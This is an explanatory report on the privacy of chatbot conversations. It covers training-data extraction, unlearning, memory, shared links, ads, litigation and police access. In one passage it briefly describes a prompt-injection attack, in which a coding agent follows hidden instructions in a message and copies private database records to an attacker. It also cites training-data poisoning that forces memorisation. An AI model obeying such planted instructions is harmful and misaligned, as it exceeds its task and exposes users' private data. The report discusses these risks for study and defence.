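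Studies of repetition give different results for repeated texts and repeated details. Banaei and colleagues inserted whole papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred across different reports explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Furukawa and Oprea also found no consistent pattern for details that appeared fewer than ten times. Mentioning an illness in five separate chats may therefore add less risk than having a company train on one chat five times.

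There is little public evidence on whether consumer chats can be extracted from commercial models. The experiments above used invented users, hospital reports or published text. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies real bot dialogues, but its targets are short records such as a restaurant's price range and area. Outsiders would struggle to prove that ChatGPT had repeated a stranger's chat, because only OpenAI and the stranger could recognise it. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that extraction doesn't happen.

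### Guessing whether a text was in the training set

**Membership inference** means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. The usual clue is that the model predicts the text better than expected. Researchers often judge membership inference tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text not used in training. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

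Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to compare how a model responds to a text when it was in the training data and when it was not. Under typical training conditions, the score for telling the two cases apart stayed below 0.7. Larger models did not always score higher. One with 85 million parameters scored 0.699, and one with about a billion scored 0.553. Repetition had a clearer effect. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

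Banaei and colleagues gave their test a twin model trained on nearly identical data without the inserted documents, an advantage no outsider has. It scored 0.767. But when they limited false alarms to 1% of untrained documents, their basic test caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. If someone applied that test to 10,000 chats, 100 of which were in the training set, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99. The test caught most documents once the training data included somewhere between four and eight copies of each.

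Training on many texts is easier to detect than training on one. With 13 matched pairs, the team's test would detect training on the collection four times out of five. The same method could in principle detect training on dozens of one person's chats, but the tester would need comparable chats that were not used in training and a nearly identical model. Planted test phrases, covered in a later section, avoid part of this problem.

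### Retraining, unlearning and differential privacy

Only retraining without a text is certain to remove its influence. This is also the most expensive remedy, because the company has to repeat all the training that followed the text's first use. If a chat was used only in fine-tuning, the company can restart from the version of the model that preceded that stage, which costs much less. In practice, most people who opt out after their chats have been used for training have to wait for the company to replace the model. Even then, the new model may retain traces of their chats if the company started from the old model's weights or trained the new one on the old model's replies.

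**Machine unlearning** tries to avoid that expense by adjusting a finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Szep and colleagues tested a method called UnDial, which lowers the probability of the words to be forgotten and trains the model to match the altered probabilities. It reduced leaks fairly reliably without much harm to the model's performance. However, they used different names for unlearning than for the later extraction tests, which suggests that the model became less likely to produce names in general, whereas a deletion request requires the company to remove one particular person's data.

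Most unlearning methods have done poorly on stricter tests. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark, compared eight methods and found that most could stop a model from repeating a text, but only one avoided severe leaks under membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data. Another 2024 study, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, stored the altered models' weights with fewer digits, a routine way to run a model more cheaply. Before this change, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Afterwards they retained 83%, because the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

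The same weakness affects models that companies train to withhold personal data. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat such data even when a user asks for it, which helps protect people using the ordinary service. But Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's developer interface and recovered passages from *New York Times* articles. The fine-tuning weakened ChatGPT's training against reciting text.

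**Differential privacy** limits the trace while the model is still training. The software caps the size of each text's correction, then adds random noise, so that no single text can change the model much. A training method is differentially private if it satisfies

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is the training method, including its random noise. D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one record, such as the chat about the diagnosis. S is any set of possible results, for example all models that would complete "Ruth Adeyemi has" with "sarcoidosis", and Pr is the probability of getting a result in that set. e is about 2.718. The privacy budget ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller value gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, which Szep and colleagues set at one in 100,000.

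For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. If training without the chat has a 1% chance of producing such a model, training with it has at most a 7.39% chance, plus δ. The bound also means that, ignoring δ, an observer who starts out 50% sure that the chat was in the training set can become at most 88% sure (7.39 ÷ 8.39) from the model. For ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the bound would allow a rise from 1% to certainty.

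By the same calculation, a membership test with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most about 7.4% of the training texts at ε = 2. Banaei and colleagues' basic test caught 3.8% on a model without differential privacy, and a refined version caught 8.8%. For an ordinary text that the model sees once, the guarantee is therefore not much better than the protection it had without differential privacy. The guarantee is most useful for unusual texts, which may leave a much stronger trace than average.

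Differential privacy can protect a single text or a whole person, depending on what the company counts as one record. Szep and colleagues counted each sample separately, so their guarantee covers one text. If a person has ten chats in the training set, each with a privacy budget of 2, the combined budget is 20, and e^20 is about 485 million, which gives no meaningful protection. To protect the person, the company must treat all their chats as one record and cap their combined effect, which usually harms the model more. Neither approach hides what other people write about that person in their own chats.

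In one of Szep and colleagues' tests on hospital reports, differential privacy cut leaked names by more than 60%, the best result of any method they tried. But training was unstable, and the models sometimes repeated themselves. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, reached ε = 2 per 1,024-token sequence, but performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Anthropic does not mention differential privacy in its account of how it prepares chats for training.

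Filtering can miss personal details and make a model less useful. When Furukawa and Oprea used Microsoft's Presidio software to remove personal details before fine-tuning, it missed nearly half the mentions of places and misidentified some medication doses as birth dates. The model also learned to write placeholders such as PERSON. It gave usable replies to only 64.3% of the medical requests that needed personal details, compared with 100% for the model trained on the unfiltered text.

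### How much of the danger lies in the model

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data. Another 43.6% dealt with direct leaks of chats, and most of these focused on technical protections that Mireshghallah and Li think miss the practical problem. Less than 8% covered the remaining risks, including software that infers private facts about people and AI agents that can access their data.

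Stored chats have caused larger known leaks than models have. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) described an open storage area belonging to the service 302.ai that contained more than 144,000 chat logs, though nobody confirmed that an intruder had copied them. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), researchers collected 102,627 conversations that people had shared by link and search engines had indexed, so anyone who found one could read it without attacking a model.

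A model can infer private facts about a user without a leak. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found that ChatGPT's memory can store sensitive facts that a user's questions only imply. Agents add another risk because they can act on data as well as read it. Mireshghallah and Li describe an attack in which a coding agent read a message containing hidden instructions, then copied private database records to a place where the attacker could see them.

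The opposing view is that extraction is the main danger, partly because a company can close an open storage area and delete old chats but has no reliable way to remove what a model has learned, which is exposed to everyone who uses the model. The danger may also grow as attacks improve. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) showed that an attacker who plants material in the training data can make a model memorise someone else's record without having seen it. Extraction then succeeded in up to 100% of attempts. This matters for chat services because anyone with an account can contribute chats to the training set. Differentially private training stopped that attack but not a second one described in the paper.

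Mireshghallah and Li accept part of this argument. They think the threat of verbatim leaks from pre-training data (the large text collections used in the first stage of training) is overrated, but they consider fine-tuning on user data a real risk. The two positions therefore differ less about private chats than their headlines suggest.

For someone deciding what to do about a chat today, the stored copies are the more pressing concern. They contain the whole conversation, and a single security mistake can expose them, whereas the best extraction experiments recover a few details about some people under favourable conditions. The training setting still deserves early attention, because deleting a saved chat next year would reduce the risk from storage, but the provider may already have trained a model on it by then. A later section covers regulators' views on whether the law treats such a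 model as holding personal data.

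## Memory, connected apps, shared links and advertising

Several everyday features pass what a user types in one chat to later conversations, other companies or strangers. Most have their own switches, separate from the training setting.

### How memory works

ChatGPT remembers in two ways, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026). A **saved memory** is a short note, such as "has sarcoidosis", which ChatGPT writes when the user asks or when it judges the fact useful. ChatGPT also draws directly on past chats, and what it takes from them changes as the user has new ones. The newest version combines this material into a summary that it keeps updating, and can add details from uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

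ChatGPT searches the user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. It can also use remembered details in web searches, so a request for a restaurant may produce a query that includes the user's diet.

Claude draws on earlier conversations through two features, memory and chat search, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (August 2026). Memory saves short entries by topic while the user chats. Chat search, for paying users, finds relevant passages in old conversations and adds them to the new one, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Each feature has its own switch, and memory is on by default for personal accounts. ChatGPT's memory was also on by default in 2025, except in the EU and some other European countries, BGR reported.

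Memory needs a separate switch from training because a user may want a service to remember them without helping to train its models. But if the training setting is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats.

Some people object to memory even when nobody else can see what it holds. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that the programmer Simon Willison didn't want his experiments with pictures of dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work. Axios calls this "context collapse", the mixing of parts of life that a person keeps separate. OpenAI's personalisation lead, Samir Ahmed, replied that memories are visible only to the user, who can delete any of them. Deleting them does help, but keeping them private doesn't address Willison's complaint, which was about how ChatGPT uses them.

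The three services treat sensitive information, such as a diagnosis, differently. Claude does not save health, religion, politics or similar topics to memory unless the user allows it, and it never saves government ID or financial account numbers. Google warned in July 2026 that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. ChatGPT may remember sensitive details that the user shares.

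### What stays after memory is off or a chat is gone

Deleting the chat about the diagnosis stops Gemini from using it for personalisation, but a saved memory made from the chat can remain in ChatGPT. Claude's memory entries also remain, which is a recent change. The new system lists topics that users can read and edit, but they have to delete the entries themselves. Claude's older system, which some Enterprise customers still use, removes a deleted conversation's contents from memory within a day.

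To remove a diagnosis from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the diagnosis, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Choosing "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. The memory summary is incomplete, so ChatGPT may still remember the diagnosis even if the summary doesn't include it.

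Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete past chats. If the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from chats still in the history, including any from when memory was off. If the user turns off a narrower control, "Reference chat history", OpenAI deletes within 30 days what ChatGPT learned from past chats, but keeps saved memories.

Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing entries but stops using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. Unlike ChatGPT, Claude does not later add conversations that took place during a pause. Pausing memory does not stop chat search, which users have to turn off separately.

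### Safety notes outside the memory settings

With memory off, ChatGPT can still use limited safety context from what OpenAI calls safety summaries. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of possible suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but does not say how many days.

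The notes exist because a question can look harmless by itself. If someone writes about wanting to die on Monday and asks how many tablets are in a standard packet on Thursday, a service that has no record of Monday's message will simply answer. OpenAI reports that its safety work raised the rate of safe responses across separate conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, which it built around difficult cases, and it does not give the starting rates.

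In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a way for users to read or correct them. OpenAI calls the situations rare, but many people could have such a summary because so many ChatGPT users discuss suicide.

### Connected apps and agents

When someone connects their mailbox to a chat service, they give the service permission to read it. If they ask "When is my scan?", the service searches the mailbox and adds the relevant emails to the conversation. The provider receives those emails, including text written by people who never agreed to its terms.

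According to Google, Gemini and connected apps exchange information from chats, location, device details, and content such as emails, files, events and photos. Google's general privacy policy covers what Gemini sends to other Google services and allows its use for product improvement. Outside companies keep what they receive under their own policies.

Users can also connect Gemini to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI services to other software. Google does not monitor or secure these custom connections and warns that they may expose passwords and accounts.

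Gemini in Chrome collects the address and content of the current tab and of any other tabs the user shares with it. This may include content that is not visible on the page. If "Keep activity" is on, Google stores information from those websites in the user's activity.

Agents need wider access because they act for the user. Gemini Spark works in a remote browser, where Google stores cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. On a Mac, it can also edit files in folders the user has chosen. To finish a task, Spark may give other companies the user's name, address or information the user considers sensitive. Google warns that Gemini can make purchases or share data unexpectedly and asks people to supervise it, which makes the agent less convenient.

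At OpenAI and Anthropic, connecting an app can also affect what the service remembers. ChatGPT may use a connected email in an answer even if the user did not mention their mailbox. Claude shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud, but Cowork sessions on the user's own computer do not use memory.

For the user, the switch that matters most is the connection itself, because the training setting doesn't control what the provider receives.

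### What opting out costs at Google

Google is the exception, because its "Keep activity" setting controls connections as well as training and storage. When it is off, users lose Spark, and Gemini loses access to Gmail and documents. Gemini still works with Phone, Messages and WhatsApp on Android phones, but it can't call or message from a smartwatch.

An agent that works for hours does need to store some information between steps. That explains why Google would require storage for Spark, but not why a person who wants Spark must also let Google train on their chats. ChatGPT and Claude users can keep their history and refuse training, so the two can be separated. (A later section covers whether European law allows a company to tie features to data use in this way.)

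Someone who rarely needs Gemini to read their email could turn the setting on for one task, then turn it off and delete that activity, though deleting it does not remove reviewed chats. Turning the setting on also restores every previously connected app, so it is worth checking the list of connections first.

Opting out does not delete what is already in Spark's remote browser and remote computer, including login cookies.

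### Shared links

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok let users create a link to a conversation. The link usually opens a snapshot of that chat without a login and gives no access to the rest of the account. The address is too long to guess, but anyone who has the link can pass it on.

In 2025, shared chats from ChatGPT, Grok and Claude appeared in search engines. Google's results included almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, according to Nolan (2026) in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*.

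Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats became searchable for different reasons. ChatGPT had offered a checkbox that let search engines find a shared chat, and many people who ticked it seem not to have understood what it did. OpenAI removed the option within days of the first reports and called it a short-lived experiment. Grok's share button created pages that search engines could list, without giving users a choice.

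An Anthropic spokesperson told Forbes that Claude chats were visible only because users had posted links to them online, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. The spokesperson also said that the company blocked search engines from crawling its site. Google replied that only a site's owner can remove a page from the web, and that a page missing from Google's results may still appear in another search engine's.

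Shared Claude chats appeared in search results again in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought them up. TechSpot counted at least 200, and some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic repeated that nobody can discover a link unless someone shares it. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the links must have appeared somewhere a search engine could see, such as a forum.

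That is plausible, but the person who posted a link may not be the person who wrote the chat. A patient might send the link to a sister, who posts it in a support group to ask for advice. Blocking crawlers does not fully keep shared chats out of search results. A search engine that is blocked from reading a page can still list its address if it finds the link elsewhere. Keeping the address out takes a separate "noindex" instruction, which the search engine can see only if it is allowed to read the page.

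Anthropic moved to block indexing after the July reports, and the chats disappeared from Google. Nolan found that many of the links still worked for anyone who already had them, so removing chats from search results does not make the shared copies private. To make a copy private, the user has to remove the link. Google lists a user's Gemini links on a page called "Your public links".

Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026) reports that some users of the Meta AI app appeared not to realise that conversations they shared were public. Gemini's Canvas tool, which lets people build and share small apps, carries a related risk because an app's creator can see and save whatever visitors type into it, and visitors cannot delete it.

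### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. They can appear on the Free and Go plans, below ChatGPT's answers and sometimes while it generates an image. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* (October 2026), the system compares the topic and intent of the current conversation with each ad's text and the advertiser's targeting choices, then ranks the ads by relevance and the advertiser's bid. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads.

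| Control | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off "Personalize ads" | OpenAI stops using other chats and ad history to choose ads | Ads based on the current chat |
| Turn off "Past chats and memory" | Past chats and memories no longer affect ads | Ads based mainly on the current chat |
| Delete ads data | Clears ad history and topics | The chats; the ads data itself for up to 30 days |
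| Ads-Free option on the Free plan | Removes ads | Fewer messages and less access to tools such as image generation |
| Plus or Pro subscription | Removes ads | The same training default as the Free plan |

Temporary chats show no ads. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalised ads begin.

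OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. It does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so a chat about a diagnosis would not carry them. OpenAI's help page doesn't make clear whether a remembered diagnosis could affect the ad beside a later chat about holidays. A user who wants to rule this out can turn off "Past chats and memory".

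Clicking an ad may also reveal something about the user to the advertiser. An advertiser that targets conversations about moving house can guess that a visitor who arrives through that ad is moving, even though OpenAI has sent it no chats.

Meta uses AI chats for advertising across its social networks. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, people's conversations with Meta AI would help decide which posts and ads they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram. A chat about hiking could lead to ads for boots. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta promised to exclude sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, but offered no setting to keep AI chats out of ad targeting entirely. The exclusions depend on software recognising the subject, and it may not recognise that a question about which chairs are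 easiest to get out of concerns health.

Google said in July 2026 that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users clearly if this changed. However, Google can still use data from actions that begin in Gemini for advertising elsewhere. For example, if a user asks Gemini to add a product to their Google shopping cart, Google saves the cart in Google Wallet and may use that data for ads, depending on the user's Wallet settings.

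That same month, Anthropic promised that Claude "remains ad-free" and that it does not sell users' data, but its policy allows it to tailor recommendations when it promotes its own services.

### The lawsuit over tracking code

In May 2026 Amargo Couture, a Californian who had asked ChatGPT about her health and finances, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that code on ChatGPT's website sent information to Meta and Google. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) sets out her account of how the code worked.

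ChatGPT gives each conversation a short title, which also becomes the title of the browser tab. ChatGPT's website contained the Meta Pixel, code that makes a visitor's browser report their activity on the page to Meta. According to the complaint, the report included the tab's title and a cookie with the person's Facebook ID, which anyone can use to find their profile. A recording of browser traffic from 28 April 2026 shows the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" being sent to Meta.

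Google's analytics code allegedly sent Google the same title, along with cookies and a scrambled version, or hash, of the user's email address. Google can hash its own account holders' addresses the same way and look for a match, even though a hash cannot simply be reversed.

The recording is good evidence that a title left the browser, and outsiders can check such traffic. It is weaker evidence of what titles reveal about sensitive chats, because the recorded title is harmless. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that a model writes these titles and may have instructions to leave out health information or personal details. Without such instructions, it could write a title such as "Living with sarcoidosis", which would reveal the illness without the rest of the conversation.

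Couture claims that OpenAI broke federal and California wiretapping laws and invaded users' privacy. She seeks $10,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater, for each federal violation, and at least $5,000 for each violation of the California law. She estimates that the class has millions of members. Another lawsuit, filed in March 2026, makes nearly identical claims about the AI search engine Perplexity.

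OpenAI asked the court on 19 August to dismiss an amended complaint. It argued that Couture was describing ordinary analytics and marketing tools as eavesdropping devices, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). It also argued that she had consented, because she used ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, which all disclose their data practices in their terms. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its policies "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

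Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reports that the amended complaint uses OpenAI's marketing against it, quoting a January document in which OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult every day. OpenAI answers that its policies make no exception for health or money. The judge had tentatively scheduled a hearing for 2 November.

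OpenAI's argument depends on how specific consent has to be. A person can accept that a company uses outside suppliers, such as for data storage, without expecting the subject of a medical question to reach Facebook. ChatGPT's ad controls would not have prevented the alleged transfers, because they apply only to ads inside ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT in a browser that was not signed in to Facebook or Google would have given the trackers less data to link to the user's account, though the scrambled email address could still have identified the user to Google.

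## Courts, police and preservation orders

In 2025, a copyright lawsuit placed a **legal hold**, a duty to preserve data for a court case, on most ChatGPT users' chats. This overrode OpenAI's deletion promises to those users.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for building AI models with its articles, and other publishers and book authors brought similar claims. They also allege that ChatGPT repeats their work in its replies. Evidence of that could be in any chat, including deleted ones.

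On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as VentureBeat (2025) reported. The order covered deleted chats, temporary chats and data that privacy law would normally require OpenAI to erase. Two weeks later Wang indicated that the order was temporary, and told both sides to plan a test of whether deleted chats differed materially from those users kept.

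According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team (now called Business), and API customers without a zero data retention contract. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu.

OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The hold did not make the chats available for training.

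Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's decisions, kept the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI was still storing a limited set of data from April to September 2025 because the Times insisted, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The set probably starts in April because chats deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day deletion period when the order arrived.

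### What a user could have known in 2025

Suppose the person with the new diagnosis had a Plus account in the United States and deleted the chat on 15 May 2025. The chat disappeared from their history as usual, and they would have expected OpenAI to delete its back-end copy by 14 June. OpenAI did not tell users about the order until 5 June, 23 days after the judge issued it. Before then, a careful reader of the privacy policy could have known that a legal hold was possible, but only someone following the court file would have known that one existed. The order was public, so OpenAI could have put a notice beside the delete button on the first day.

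After 5 June, users could learn that their plan was covered and who could open the stored copy of a chat, but not how long OpenAI would keep it, because the company did not know. They also could not withdraw the chat. OpenAI announced the September end date on 22 October, almost four weeks after it had passed, and gave no date for erasing the chats it still held. It has not offered users a way to check whether theirs are among them.

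### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats. According to OpenAI's (2025) objection of 10 December, they first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business plans and the API. A chat written in mid-2025 is too recent to be in the sample, whether or not it was deleted.

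OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs. If the total is 20 billion, each chat has about a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so someone with a thousand chats from those two years could expect one of them to be included.

The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant part. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats. OpenAI offered to find those by searching for matching text and to describe the rest with statistics. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that chats with no copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.

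In its objection, OpenAI called this "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal court. It argued that its filter does not remove what people write about their money or immigration status. It also pointed out that the court had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure, while ChatGPT's users had no chance to object. A Times spokesperson told Fox News (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*) that no user's privacy was at risk, since OpenAI would anonymise the chats itself and a protective order would restrict their use.

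OpenAI is right about the limits of its filter, but it gives its own contractors chats cleaned with a filter that has the same limits. Its better argument was for a narrower search, because finding copied news articles doesn't require reading strangers' questions about immigration.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that he gave weight to the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million and to the removal of identifying details. He also considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. This reasoning fits saved chats, but fits badly with chats that users deleted and OpenAI kept only under a court order. The publishers have asked for deleted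 chats too.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections of 78 million and 10 million logs, once the parties had agreed how to de-identify them, according to the order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs are valuable to the publishers because they date from before OpenAI added a filter that stops ChatGPT from reciting protected text.

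In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A company that deletes chats on schedule can thus be accused of destroying evidence, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep more. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on whether the main claims need a trial (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

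### How individual chats reach courts and police

The Times case involves millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. Courts that want one person's chats usually get them from that person. In August 2026, The Washington Post reported that it had found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). In many of these cases, the logs came from the user's own devices. The true number must be higher, because the Post searched public records and local news, and police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect.

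| Route | Source of the copy | What it requires | Effect of deleting the chat earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with consent | User's phone or computer | The user's agreement | Usually removes it |
| Search or seizure by warrant | User's phone, computer or papers | A judge's approval | Usually removes it, but not exports or printouts |
| Discovery, the exchange of evidence before a civil trial | User's account or devices | A lawsuit involving the user | Removes it, but may count as destroying evidence |
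| Subpoena or warrant to the provider | Provider's servers | A valid legal demand | Works after the back-end copy expires, unless a legal hold or safety exception applies |
| Report by the provider | Provider's servers | The provider's own decision | Little, once systems have flagged the chat |

Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, let police search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars in a car park. The police found that he had asked ChatGPT that night whether "they" could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent to such searches, although the US constitution generally lets them refuse unless police have a warrant.

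In civil cases, the other side's lawyers can request a user's chats. When a teenager known as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, the companies' lawyers put on the public record the private questions he had asked ChatGPT about his father. In Michigan, a tyre salesman whose former employer was suing him had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email. The judge treated his conduct as compelling evidence that he had intentionally held back information, and made him pay some of the employer's legal fees. People in a lawsuit can have a duty to preserve evidence themselves, so clearing a chat history at that point may harm them more than the chats would.

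Police can also use a prompt to find the person who wrote it. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to search for particular prompts and identify the person who typed them.

Providers sometimes report users to the police without being asked. According to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, OpenAI notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", while Anthropic discloses limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. In May 2026 the FBI passed on an OpenAI report about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. Zhou pleaded guilty and received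 eight years of probation.

OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to its transparency data as reported by Waldvogel and De Vynck. That is about one account for every ten million weekly users. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a count of 3.16 million US accounts whose details Google, Meta and Apple shared with the authorities between 2014 and 2024, but that count covers all their services. The OpenAI figure excludes searches of people's own devices, and OpenAI declined to tell the Post how often it reports users on its own initiative.

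### Heppner and the Claude chats

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude to draft reports on his possible defence and later gave them to his lawyers, who had not asked for them. When the FBI searched his home, it seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence.

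*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) appears to be the first US ruling on whether attorney-client privilege protects a suspect's chats with a public AI service. Judge Jed Rakoff decided that it did not protect Heppner's chats with Claude, for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't give any. Sending the chats to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also denied them protection as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested them.

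The confidentiality point is the weakest of the three. Email providers also reserve the right to give data to the authorities, yet an email to a lawyer can be privileged. The training point was also broader than Anthropic's practice, since training was off by default until autumn 2025. But opting out would probably not have changed the outcome for Heppner, because the policy's disclosure terms applied either way and Claude is not a lawyer.

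Rakoff suggested that the result might differ if a lawyer told a client to use Claude, since the service could then resemble an expert working for the lawyer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, lists other questions the ruling left open, including whether it applies to non-public AI tools and to providers with different privacy policies.

A Michigan court reached the opposite result the same month. Sohyon Warner was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to help draft her filings (NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, 2026). Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held that her prompts and the replies were protected work product (Cleary Gottlieb, *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, 2026). The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Warner was preparing her own case and Heppner had lawyers to do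 it. But people who cannot afford a lawyer have the most reason to ask a chatbot, and *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) criticises Rakoff's ruling as a threat to the legal help that AI could give them.

Heppner's trial ended in May with convictions for securities fraud and wire fraud, among other charges.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and she opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence in California, and it wanted her chats kept under seal.

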